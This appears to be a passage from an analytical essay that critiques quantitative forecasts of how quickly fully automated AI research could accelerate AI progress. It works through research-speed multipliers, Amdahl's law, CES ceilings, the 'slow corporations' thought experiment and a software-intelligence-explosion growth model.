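The biggest gain comes from how the company divides its chips among teams. Normally a top-priority team might get 20% of them. Giving that team all the chips would make it only about 1.5 times faster, because they would sit idle while the team wrote code. With near-instant coding, the team could use all the chips and go almost five times faster. The forecasters estimated that this flexibility would make the company as a whole 1.5 to 3 times faster. They also included gains from smaller experiments, fewer wasted runs and more informative tests, then lowered the estimate slightly for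 shared blind spots. The result was a speedup of 5.8 times, which they rounded down to 5.

For the superhuman researcher, the same method gives 417. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this felt too high and preferred the 26. They were probably right, because the savings overlap. Stopping a bad experiment early saves nothing if careful design has already prevented it. But the 5 for the coder comes from the same method, and they acknowledge that this is a reason to think 5 is too high.

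### Five interviews

Their third estimate uses interviews conducted in March 2024 for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). Five current or former researchers at leading AI companies imagined a company where 30 digital copies had replaced each employee, all as able as that employee and 30 times faster. The supply of chips kept growing at its usual rate, and the company had extra chips to run the copies on. The interviewer then asked how long it would take to make the progress that would otherwise take 3, 10 or 30 years. Not everyone answered for those periods.

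| Researcher | Shorter period | Longer period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2 (1.5 times faster) | 30 years in 10 (3 times) |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 (3.3 times) | |
| 3 | | 60 years in 3 (20 times) |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3 (10 times) | 10 years in 3 or 4 (about 3 times) |
| 5 | 3 years in 1 (3 times) | 10 years in 1 or 2 (5 to 10 times) |

The interviewees also disagreed on whether the speed-up would grow or shrink over time. One expected the easy advances to run out, after which further progress would need more chips. Another expected a new paradigm within 3 to 10 years, as important as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), and thought abundant labour would help most in finding it.

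Most of them saw the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so more labour wouldn't help enormously. They differed most about the savings. Researcher 5 thought eliminating bugs would speed up experiments by 5%, while researchers 3 and 4 each said 2 to 5 times. Researcher 3 thought sharing out resources better could speed up a project by 10 to 100 times, but researcher 4 thought it didn't matter very much.

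Kokotajlo and Lifland took 5 as the typical answer for overall progress. They doubled it, because about half of ordinary AI progress comes from more training compute, which the extra labour doesn't speed up. Then they multiplied by 2.5, because the AIs would all be as good as the best researcher, and got 24. They were surprised at how closely this matched the 26 from the polls.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because both calculations use the factor of 2.5 from the same eight friends and only the first deducts for lack of diversity. The interviewees imagined copies of a whole, varied workforce, so switching to copies of the best researcher should reduce diversity in the second calculation too. With the same deduction, the interviews would give about 12.

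The interviews also confirm that listing savings one by one leads to overestimates. When Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied each interviewee's separate savings, the typical result was 14, compared with 5 when the same people estimated the total directly. Forethought found its interviewees through professional contacts and thinks they mostly represent researchers who expect fast progress, so even 5 may be too high.

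### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law is a rule from computer engineering about speeding up part of a process. If a fraction p of the work goes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding takes half of researchers' time and an AI makes it 30 times faster, research speeds up by 1.9 times. Even instant coding would only double the pace. Critics of fast takeoff use this reasoning to argue that the tasks AI can't speed up will limit overall progress. If AI couldn't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, such as collecting data from people, research could become at most 10 times faster.

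Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the law assumes researchers keep doing the same tasks. They imagine an AI that is no faster than people at running experiments, which takes up half of the work, but is far better at choosing them. If each experiment is ten times as informative, progress is ten times faster, even though running the experiments takes as long as before.

This is correct, because Amdahl's law limits how many experiments a company completes but not how much it learns from each. But the reply only works for better researchers, not faster ones. An AI that thinks 30 times faster than the people it replaces, but has no better judgement, still has to wait for the experiments.

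Speedups can also exceed the law's limit when the mix of tasks changes. When coding takes almost no time, researchers can write more code to use less of whatever is still scarce, for example by testing an idea at a smaller scale. The coder's multiplier of 5 depends on this, because coding is half of the work and the law would otherwise limit the multiplier to 2.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, offers some evidence that the mix of coding and other work does change as coding gets faster. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code they produce. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the mix were fixed, three quarters of those lines would have to be padding,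 and Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the count by more than about a factor of two. But some of the extra code is surely for things that nobody would have bothered with before, so eight times the code could still mean a modest gain in research.

The possible gains from better judgement are harder to estimate. In Forethought's interviews, one researcher thought that people already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much anyone could improve. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so an AI that could pick them out would gain a lot. A commenter on LessWrong added that researchers get their judgement mostly from experience with experiments. If so, a shortage of chips would also slow the development of the judgement that is supposed to compensate for it.

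### Multipliers of 250 and 2,000

The later multipliers depend almost entirely on judgement, because the speed and number of the AIs stay the same by definition. In the survey of eight friends, the median estimate was that the gap in research taste alone between a company's median and best researchers is worth a factor of 3.25. The superintelligent researcher is two such steps above the best human, which multiplies the pace by 3.25², or about 10, and raises the multiplier from 25 to 250.

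For superintelligence, Kokotajlo and Lifland used their estimate that the last stretch is 1.25 times as long as the one before. That would multiply the pace of progress by 10^1.25, or about 18. They reduced this factor to 8 because they expected diminishing returns, which gave a total progress multiplier of 2,000.

So these figures extend what eight people said about their colleagues to minds far beyond any of them. The forecasters argue that research skill varies widely among people and shows no sign of levelling off at the top, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the best living researcher were as good as possible. They guess that a thousand Earths' worth of people would include someone about ten times better than the best today, and that minds unlike ours could be much better still. This is a good argument that minds could be better at research than any human, but it doesn't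 establish how much better. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare themselves to a caveman who has waded into the sea until it is too deep to stand, and wonders how deep it gets miles from shore.

### Whether there is a ceiling

The formula s^(1−β) has no upper limit, so it implies that researchers with enough speed could make progress a million times faster on today's chips. It is a form of what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function, in which the pace of progress here is labour^(1−β) × compute^β. Labour includes speed, and the exponents are the weights on the two inputs. With equal weights, 30 times the labour gives √30, or about 5.5, times the progress.

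People who doubt fast takeoffs prefer a more general formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. With equal weights it is:

pace = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily labour can replace compute. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the pace can't exceed (½)^(1/ρ) times today's, however much labour is added. At ρ = −0.5, this ceiling is 2², or 4 times today's pace.

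| Elasticity (ρ) | Progress from 30 times the labour | Progress from 900 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0) | 5.5 times | 30 times | none |
| 0.83 (−0.2) | 4.1 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.67 (−0.5) | 2.9 times | 3.7 times | 4 times |
| 0.5 (−1) | 1.9 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

The bottom row applies Amdahl's law with half of the work sped up. The values in the rows are fairly close at 30 times the labour but far apart at 900, so a modest early speed-up would be weak evidence about whether a ceiling exists.

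Tom Davidson set out this objection and answered it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Estimates of the elasticity from other parts of the economy imply ceilings between 2 and 100 times, but he thinks they are weak evidence about AI research. The ratio of labour to capital varied by perhaps a factor of two in the underlying data, whereas a takeoff would change it by a factor of thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of workers getting smarter or thinking faster.

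Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments, not chips as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on AI of a given ability, so the input that was supposed to stay fixed grows too. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that better algorithms don't provide more of those. Davidson replies that such experiments have become scarcer over the past decade, because training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithms have kept improving.

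Davidson's best guess is that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, which means a ceiling of at least 32 times or no ceiling at all. His main reason is that he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, given everything that abundant labour could do to save compute. His estimate of ρ therefore rests partly on his view of the ceiling and can't independently support it. He admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats easy substitution between labour and compute as one of two necessary conditions for an intelligence explosion, so a good measurement of how easily they substitute would be valuable.

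The ceiling depends on the weights as well as the elasticity. Equal weights are a convenient assumption, and nobody has shown that they describe AI companies today. At an elasticity of 0.67, cutting the weight on compute from a half to a fifth raises the ceiling from 4 times to 25 times.

Respondents to the small Slack poll thought that a tenth of the compute would cut their pace by 40%, but that ten times the compute would raise it by only 18%. Under Cobb-Douglas, a 40% loss from the cut would imply a 67% gain from the increase. A CES formula with an elasticity of about 0.64 and a weight of about 0.12 on compute fits both answers. Under that formula, thinking 30 times faster gives 11 times the progress, and the gain from speed alone is capped at about 40 times. The answers show that a person can believe in a ceiling and still expect a large gain from the first thirtyfold speed-up, though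 half a dozen informal answers can't establish that there is one.

### Slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* asks the reverse question: how much worse off would a company be with slower staff? It compares three imaginary companies with the same total computing power, measured in years of use of an H100, a standard AI chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
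|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | As at leading AI companies | As good as the world's best 100 |
| Total compute | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. SlowCorp has the same total compute, but its staff have only a week to use it. Greenblatt, who wrote most of the piece, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. Anyone who accepts Greenblatt's guess about SlowCorp should therefore expect AutomatedCorp to make progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, unless there is some reason for gains in labour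 to stop mattering at exactly the current human level. Greenblatt's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would be 20 times faster.

AutomatedCorp's staff correspond roughly to the superhuman researchers in *AI 2027*, so Greenblatt's estimate of 20 can be compared with the forecast's 25. But the 25 includes a deduction for the AIs' lack of diversity, which Greenblatt assumes they have overcome. Without that deduction, Kokotajlo and Lifland would have got about 52, more than twice Greenblatt's estimate. The estimates also aren't independent, because Lifland was involved in both.

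The argument assumes that multiplying labour by some factor speeds up progress as much as dividing it by that factor slows progress down. This isn't true in a CES formula with a low elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.67 and with equal weights, a company with a thirtieth of the labour would be 10.5 times slower, but one with 30 times the labour would be only 2.9 times faster. Someone who accepts this formula can agree with Greenblatt about SlowCorp and still reject his conclusion. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a wheat farm, which would produce far less with a hundredth of the water but hardly any more with a hundred times as much.

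Greenblatt answers with another thought experiment, about aliens who have our computers but think 50 times more slowly, and whose AI researchers are only as good as our median ones. They could use the wheat argument to conclude that faster thinking would hardly help them, and they would be wrong, since becoming like us would help them a great deal. Unless we know something about AI research that they don't, we shouldn't be confident that our own position is special. I find no flaw in this as an argument against assuming that we are already near the limit of what faster thinking can achieve.

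 It gives no figure for how far above us the ceiling might be, though.

Commenters under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* found a weakness in the first comparison. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher but doesn't know how to use them, because the field developed its methods for a very different balance of people and chips. A normal training run takes longer than SlowCorp's entire week. A company that had always worked under these conditions would have automated more of its experiments and learned to train models in a day, so it would do much better. Part of SlowCorp's handicap therefore comes from the sudden change in conditions. A sudden change would, if anything, slow AutomatedCorp down too, although its staff have 50 years of their own time to adapt. The tenfold figure is therefore less secure as a minimum, and the commenter who raised the point had no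 idea how fast a well-adapted SlowCorp would be.

Others returned to the size of experiments. Researchers could not have developed today's reasoning models by running any number of tests on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, because it was too weak for the techniques to work. Greenblatt suggested that AutomatedCorp could settle for smaller final models, so that its chips could run many experiments near full size. By his estimate, it might have to train with about a thousandth of the computation, which would set it back a bit over four years of algorithmic progress at the normal rate. At 20 times the normal rate, it would make that up in under three months.

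## From human-only years to calendar time

If the speed-up is constant, calendar time is human-only time divided by the speed-up, so four human-only years of research at five times the speed take 0.8 calendar years. But AI keeps improving between milestones, and each improvement speeds up the search for the next. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation, the speed-up therefore rises from 5 at the superhuman coder to 25 at the superhuman researcher, 250 at the superintelligent researcher, and 2,000 at superintelligence.

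### The conversion formula

Let H be the length of a stretch in human-only years, and let m1 and m2 be the multipliers at its start and end. The simulation raises the multiplier exponentially, so each human-only year of progress multiplies it by the same factor. Halfway from 25 to 250, for example, it is about 79 (25 × √10), well below the midpoint of 137.5. After p human-only years of progress, the multiplier is:

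m = m1 × (m2/m1)^(p/H)

At that point, one more human-only year of progress takes 1/m calendar years. Adding up 1/m over the whole stretch, from p = 0 to p = H, gives the calendar time. Plotted against p, 1/m is a decaying exponential that falls from 1/m1 to 1/m2, at a proportional rate of ln(m2/m1)/H per human-only year. The area under such a curve is the total drop divided by the rate of decay:

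calendar time = H × (1/m1 − 1/m2) / ln(m2/m1)

| Stretch | Human-only years | Multiplier | Calculation | Calendar years | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder to researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 4 × 0.16 / 1.609 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| Researcher to superintelligent researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 19 × 0.036 / 2.303 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 95 × 0.0035 / 2.079 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

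The calculated times add up to about 0.85 years, or just over ten months. The average speed-ups are about 10, 64 and 594 times. These are closer to the starting multipliers than to the final ones because the company spends most of its time at the slower speeds. Getting from the superhuman researcher to the superintelligent one takes 108 days, and the first half of the human-only years accounts for 82 of them.

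The formula gives 0.40 years for the stretch from coder to researcher, but the published median is 0.3. The difference comes from the 15% chance that this stretch takes no time. Including that chance lowers the median to about 3.4 human-only years, which the formula converts to 0.34 calendar years.

The formula also reproduces the published 90th percentile for this stretch, 0.95 years, if the human-only range ends at 10 years. So the simulation apparently used 10 years, not the 20 that the forecasters mention elsewhere as their 90th percentile. With 20, the 90th percentile for this stretch would have been nearly two years.

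Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80% interval of 0.04 to 56 years for getting from the superhuman researcher to the superintelligent one, but the upper end doesn't fit the formula, which converts their human-only range of 2.3 to 380 years to 0.04 to 5.9 years. Their dates agree with the formula. They expect the coder in March 2027 and put the 90th percentile for the superintelligent researcher in 2034. A gap of 56 years would push that into the 2080s. The most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point in 5.6, though there is no mention of it in the notes that accompany the code.

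The published dates also put superintelligence 13 months after the coder, while the three published medians add up to nine months. Both can be right because each stretch could take very long, and with three stretches there is a good chance that at least one runs well past its median. The *AI 2027* story takes nine months, from March to December; its plot was fixed before the forecast adjustments were finished.

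### The shape of the curve

The exponential rise is an assumption. Progress happens m times faster than humans alone would manage, and each unit of progress raises the multiplier m by a fixed factor, so in calendar time m grows at a rate proportional to m², which is faster than exponential growth. If the curve from 25 to 250 continued, the multiplier would reach infinity 12 days after it passed 250. The simulation avoids this by switching to a flatter curve at each milestone. The acceleration within each stretch therefore comes from the forecasters' choice of curve and their two multipliers, so a run of the simulation isn't evidence that AI progress would accelerate.

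*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, objects to the same curve in the group's separate model of the years before the superhuman coder. That model moves forward one day at a time, calculating each day's progress and raising the research speed accordingly. Titotal found little justification for the curve and tested it by running it backwards. It implied that AI had a speed-up factor of about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that the chatbots and coding assistants of the time had slowed researchers down.

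That is a fair complaint about a curve that starts in the present, where existing data contradict it. It matters less for takeoff, because the forecasters estimated the multiplier at both ends of each stretch and use the curve only to connect them. Two extreme cases show how much a wrong curve could matter. If the multiplier stayed flat until AI reached the next milestone, the three stretches would take 0.8, 0.76 and 0.38 years, or about 1.9 in total. If it jumped to the higher value at the start of each stretch, they would take a little over three months in total. Anyone who accepts the milestones and their multipliers must therefore also accept a typical takeoff of less than two years, whatever the shape of the curve.

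### Changing the inputs

The totals in the next table, which are not Kokotajlo and Lifland's, come from putting different numbers into the formula while keeping everything else at the forecasters' medians.

| Change | Coder to researcher | Researcher to superintelligent researcher | Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
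| Middle stretch takes 60 human-only years | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| All multipliers halved | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 1.7 |
| Multiplier never exceeds 25 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Multiplier never exceeds 15 | 0.49 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| Multiplier never exceeds 7 | 0.68 | 2.7 | 13.6 | 17 |

Tripling the human-only time for the middle stretch adds only about eight months to takeoff. This slightly understates the effect of the sceptic's assumption, though, because the forecasters calculated their human-only times from one another. In their formula, a middle stretch of 60 years means humans need ten years, instead of five, to get from an automated median researcher to the superhuman one. The same assumption lengthens the coder-to-researcher stretch to about nine years and the last stretch to about 560. With all three changes, takeoff takes about 2.8 years.

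Even then, the calendar time grows much less than the human-only time, which goes from 118 years to about 630. Most of the added years fall in the last stretch, when the AIs do more than a year of human research every day. In the median case, the last stretch's 95 human-only years take only two months of calendar time.

Halving every multiplier has the same effect as doubling every human-only time, because only their ratio matters. Lowering the multipliers can therefore be partly offset by shortening the human-only times. One commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* thought the multipliers were too high but the human-only times were also somewhat too long. The commenter expected a takeoff only somewhat slower than the forecast, though with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

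For the forecasters at FutureSearch, the corrections don't cancel. They estimated that the middle stretch would take 11.5 human-only years and one calendar year, but Kokotajlo and Lifland's multipliers would turn those 11.5 years into 0.18 calendar years. Getting a year from the formula requires cutting the multipliers from 25 and 250 to about 4.5 and 45. FutureSearch gave both estimates directly and may not have had any such curve in mind. Still, this suggests that its forecasters expected about as much help from a superhuman researcher as Kokotajlo and Lifland expect from a superhuman coder.

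### What speed alone would achieve

Capping the multiplier causes the largest changes in the table. The forecasters estimate that a company would get a multiplier of seven if its researchers worked 30 times faster on the same chips. With only that gain, takeoff would take about 17 years. Having 30 times as many workers would raise the multiplier to about 21, before any deduction for copies sharing the same blind spots, and shorten takeoff to about six years.

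Unlimited coding labour wouldn't be enough either. Lifland recalled on AXRP that in his group's newer model, infinite coding labour speeds up software progress about 15 times. A company with that much labour could write any program instantly, but it would still have to choose which experiments to run on a fixed number of chips. If the speedup were capped at 15 times, takeoff would take about eight years.

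Takeoff can therefore take about a year only if AI gets better at research taste, which accounts for nearly all of the increase in the multiplier after the superhuman researcher. Lifland said a very fast intelligence explosion, if one happens, will probably come mostly from taste. In his model, an AI with five times better taste gets five times as much out of each unit of experiment compute, so better taste directly offsets the shortage of chips.

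Under the cap of 25, the AI keeps improving until it exceeds the best human researcher by as much as the forecast requires, but research goes no faster than before. This could happen if the results of experiments were mostly unpredictable, so that even an excellent researcher had to run nearly as many of them as a good one. With this cap, takeoff would take five years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the opposite. They think an AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better than the best people at choosing experiments, apart from any advantage in running them. The forecast requires the multiplier to rise 80-fold after the superhuman researcher, which would fit within that limit. Second Thoughts broke down a slightly larger figure, the 2,500-fold speed-up in the *AI 2027* story. AIs might choose experiments 10 times better, learn 5 times more from each, avoid the bugs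 that would have ruined half the experiments, and use a 25th of the computing power per experiment, which multiplies to 2,500. The essay called any one of these a remarkable achievement, and avoiding all of those bugs, the least impressive of them, accounts for only a factor of two.

The exact size of the gain from taste doesn't change the forecast much. The tenfold rise over the middle stretch assumes that a company's best researchers have 3.25 times the taste of its median researchers. If the gap is only a factor of 2, the multiplier rises from 25 to 100 instead of 250. If it still rises eightfold on the last stretch, takeoff takes 1.2 years, which is fairly close to the forecast. Changing the multipliers gives a takeoff of five years or more only if better taste soon stops helping or the multipliers are all several times too high. I don't think a survey of eight friends could rule out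 either possibility.

### Omissions from the simulation

Jurkovic and Lifland write in *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, the documentation for the code, that they lacked the time to include uncertainty about the multipliers, so every run of the simulation uses 5, 25, 250 and 2,000. The published date ranges therefore reflect only uncertainty about the human-only times. They do not include the interval of 8 to 139 around the survey-based multiplier for the superhuman researcher.

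Takeoff takes about 2.1 years if the multiplier for the superhuman researcher is 8, and less than four months if it is 139, with the later multipliers scaled in proportion. Drawing the multipliers at random from such a range would leave the median about where it is and widen the forecast in both directions. This range covers only cases in which taste keeps helping, so it leaves out the capped ones. A forecaster who gave the capped cases a one-in-four chance could keep a median of around a year, but would have to allow a one-in-four chance that takeoff lasts five years or more.

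The simulation also has no fixed delays. The multiplier rises smoothly with progress, as if every better algorithm immediately produced a better AI researcher. At the fast end of the forecast this becomes hard to believe. The low estimate for the last stretch is 2.4 human-only years, which the formula turns into a day and a half. (The published figure of 0.01 years is nearer four days. A simulation that moves in daily steps would need three, so rounding probably explains the difference.)

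Training a leading model from scratch now takes about three months, longer than the median for the whole last stretch. If the company had to do this once per stretch, takeoff would take about 1.6 years instead of 0.85. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that after the superhuman coder, the company in their scenario generally updates an existing model, sometimes after distilling it into another one, rather than training from scratch. That would avoid most of the delay if the best new ideas can be added to an existing model. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* suggests another possible delay, between the creation of an AI that can do all the research and its adoption throughout the company. The paper grants that this delay might be immaterial inside a leading AI company, and offers it only to show that the forecast could be missing something.

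The simulation also leaves out growth in training and experiment compute, which would speed up takeoff. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), for comparison, the share of research tasks that AI can do depends on computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so more chips can substitute for better algorithms.

A rough correction can account for growth in computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of recent progress to training compute, so a year of that growth is at first worth about one human-only year of software research. It becomes worth more as ideas get harder to find. If each doubling of total research effort brings the same gain, as the forecasters assume, a year of human research achieves a tenth as much once total effort is ten times larger. A year of growth in computing power is then worth ten years of human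 research.

In the median case, this correction shortens takeoff by only about three weeks, because the AIs are already so fast that more chips add little. But if the multiplier never exceeds 7, the correction shortens takeoff from 17 years to about nine, even without counting the extra experiments that more chips would allow. The takeoff times in the table's slow rows are therefore too long, and the error is largest in the slowest rows.

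The correction matters most for the extreme tail, where the last stretch takes a million human-only years, which the formula converts to about 1,700 calendar years. The tail confused some readers because the published chart seems to drop to zero around 2032. Commenters explained that the curve stays just above zero, at less than 1% a year, for a very long time. If computing power kept growing at its recent pace, the 1,700 years would shrink to about 60. Growth probably won't stay that fast for that long, and Lifland said on AXRP that he expects it to slow a lot in the 2030s. But even much slower growth would eventually add more progress than another few hundred thousand years of human research on the same chips.

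## Growth theory: when self-improvement accelerates and when it fades

Economists can study takeoff without estimating how long humans alone would need. They write an equation for how fast researchers improve software, replace the researchers with AI, and check whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. The equation derives from Charles Jones's 1995 work on economic growth. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden applied it to AI in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

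### The law of motion

Let S be the level of AI software, L the amount of research labour and C the computing power for experiments. The equation is:

growth rate of S = constant × (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(−β)

The bracket is the Cobb-Douglas combination of labour and compute, with α as the weight on labour. The exponent λ is below 1 and represents the penalty on parallel work. If λ is 0.6, doubling both labour and compute makes software grow only about 1.5 times faster. The last term represents ideas getting harder to find. Each doubling of software divides the growth rate from the same research effort by 2^β.

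Once AI does the research, labour depends on software. Software that is twice as good lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L rises in proportion to S. If C stays fixed, the equation reduces to:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(αλ − β)

The product αλ, which Davidson and Houlden call p, measures how strongly extra labour speeds up research. Growth accelerates if p is larger than β, because the growing AI workforce more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find, and fades if p is smaller. The ratio p/β is r, the returns to software research, so the threshold is r = 1. Each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before.

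As before, r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. Economists can estimate r from data on human research instead of a thought experiment.

Suppose software has been doubling every three months, full automation makes research eight times faster, and p is 0.3. The first doubling then takes 11.4 days, and the pace after that depends on r.

| | r = 2 | r = 0.5 |
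|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.90 | 1.23 |
| First five doublings, in days | 11.4, 10.3, 9.3, 8.4, 7.5 | 11.4, 14.1, 17.3, 21.3, 26.2 |
| Time for 10 doublings | 75 days | 346 days |
| Time for 20 doublings | 101 days | 8.5 years |
| Time for 30 doublings | 110 days | 69 years |

With r at 2, the equation fits infinitely many doublings into 116 days, which is impossible, so it must stop holding before then. With r at 0.5, the eleventh doubling takes 91 days, the same three months a doubling took before automation. When that doubling begins, the company has the equivalent of a thousand times as many AI researchers as it started with, but the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas has cancelled the whole eightfold speed-up.

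### Turning speed and skill into workers

Better software allows more copies of an AI and also makes each copy faster or smarter, but the equation combines these gains in a single variable, S. Davidson and Houlden therefore measure every improvement in terms of extra workers. An improvement counts as one doubling of software if it speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would.

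The penalty on parallel work doesn't apply when researchers think faster, so a speedup helps more than the same multiple of researchers. With α at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 30^0.3, or 2.8, times faster, while having the same researchers think 30 times faster makes it 30^0.5, or 5.5, times faster. To match that speedup by only adding researchers, the company would need about 290 times as many. Each doubling of speed has the same effect as about 1.7 doublings of the workforce.

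Skill is harder to convert into an equivalent number of extra copies. Davidson and Houlden estimate how many times the number of copies would have to double to be as useful as training the AI with twice the effective compute. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden settle on 2, which doubles their estimate of r.

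In the online discussion of the paper, a reader doubted that any number of ordinary researchers could do in a month what a superintelligent one could. Davidson agreed that greater intelligence would probably account for most of the progress. He converted gains in ability into numbers of researchers in small steps. If a slightly better than average researcher is worth three average ones, and this speeds up research 1.5 times, he assumes that each further equal step in ability, up to a genius and beyond, speeds it up by the same factor. He conceded that this combines two unrealistic assumptions, that ability is interchangeable with numbers and that more copies always help, and hoped that the errors roughly cancel.

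Davidson also checked the conversion against other people's estimates. His median figures imply that ten times the effective compute makes research four times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey about the best and median researchers, combined with Greenblatt's estimate of how much compute separates them, gave a speedup of only 2.2 times. Davidson thought that figure somewhat too low, because Greenblatt assumes that part of the compute goes to extra copies and faster thinking. But using 2.2 in the rest of the calculation lowers the median r from 1.2 to about 0.7, which means self-improvement fades instead of accelerating.

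### The four inputs

The simulation starts with the workforce that the five interviewees imagined, with 30 copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times faster. Davidson and Houlden think this workforce is probably closer to the superhuman coder than to the superhuman researcher. They hold computing power fixed and draw four numbers at random from these ranges.

| Input | Range | Median | Basis |
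|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 | 8 | Interviews, a poll, lists of savings and the formula above |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | Historical data, with five adjustments |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of ordinary AI progress | 6 to 16 | 11 | A comparison with human learning, then guesses |
| Effect of parallel labour (p) | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | λ of 0.6 times α of 0.5 |

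Most of Davidson and Houlden's estimates of the initial speed-up are higher than 8. The five interviews give 10 or 28, depending on whether researchers estimated the total savings or the separate savings. The poll about working with less compute gives 21, and the formula gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AIs will already have made the easiest improvements by the time full automation arrives.

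The median r is well below the 4 implied by Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess about the first stretch. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of about a 60% chance that progress will accelerate follows directly from the range they chose for r, 58% of which lies above 1 on a logarithmic scale. The value of p affects how quickly progress accelerates, but not whether it does.

The distance to the limits has the weakest support. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person learns everything they know with about 10^24 computing operations. They suppose that training the first AI to automate research takes 10^28, which would make human learning 10,000 times more efficient. Allowing for uncertainty, they put the gap between 100-fold and a million-fold. They then list ways to improve on human learning.

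| Improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| More experience, since the brain gets little data for its size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only what is relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
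| Direct communication between AIs | 3 to 10 times |

These gains multiply to between 10^4 and about 10^14. Davidson and Houlden found the upper figure extreme and suspected that some of the gains overlap, so they cut it to 10^10. Including the gap between the AI and human learning gives a total of 10^6 to 10^16. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they count each factor of ten as a year of ordinary progress.

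In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit, so progress that starts with r above 1 accelerates at first and then slows. Davidson and Houlden say this rule could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse long before the limit, perhaps because further gains need experiments too large for the company's chips, or they might stay high until the limit is close.

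### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden, like Kokotajlo and Lifland, attribute half of recent AI progress to software. With software doubling every three months, a year of ordinary AI progress therefore equals eight software doublings. If all four inputs are at their medians, software doubles about 35 times in the first year, which equals 4.4 years of ordinary progress. Research peaks at almost 11 times its old pace after a little less than five months, when r drops below 1. The second year brings only about 1.5 years of ordinary progress.

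Over many random draws, the simulation gives these chances:

| Ordinary AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden advise rounding to one significant figure. For scale, about three years passed between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and another three between ChatGPT and o3, an early reasoning model. By their rough calculation, the simulation gives about a 20% chance that takeoff is faster than in Kokotajlo and Lifland's median scenario.

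The ten-year result depends heavily on the guesses about limits. In four out of ten draws, software reaches its limit after less than ten years of progress, so ten years of progress in one year is impossible regardless of the other inputs. Thirty years in one is impossible in every draw. When another reader suggested the limits could be much further away, Davidson raised the upper bound on improvements over human learning from 10^10 to 10^16. This raised the chance of ten years in one by about ten percentage points but hardly changed the chance of three years in one.

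The equation also implies a human-only timeline, which nobody had to guess. If the company's human staff and chips stayed as they were just before automation, the first doubling of software would take three months with the median inputs. Each later doubling would take longer, and the 24 doublings that make up three years of ordinary progress would take about 124 years, compared with a little over seven months for the AIs.

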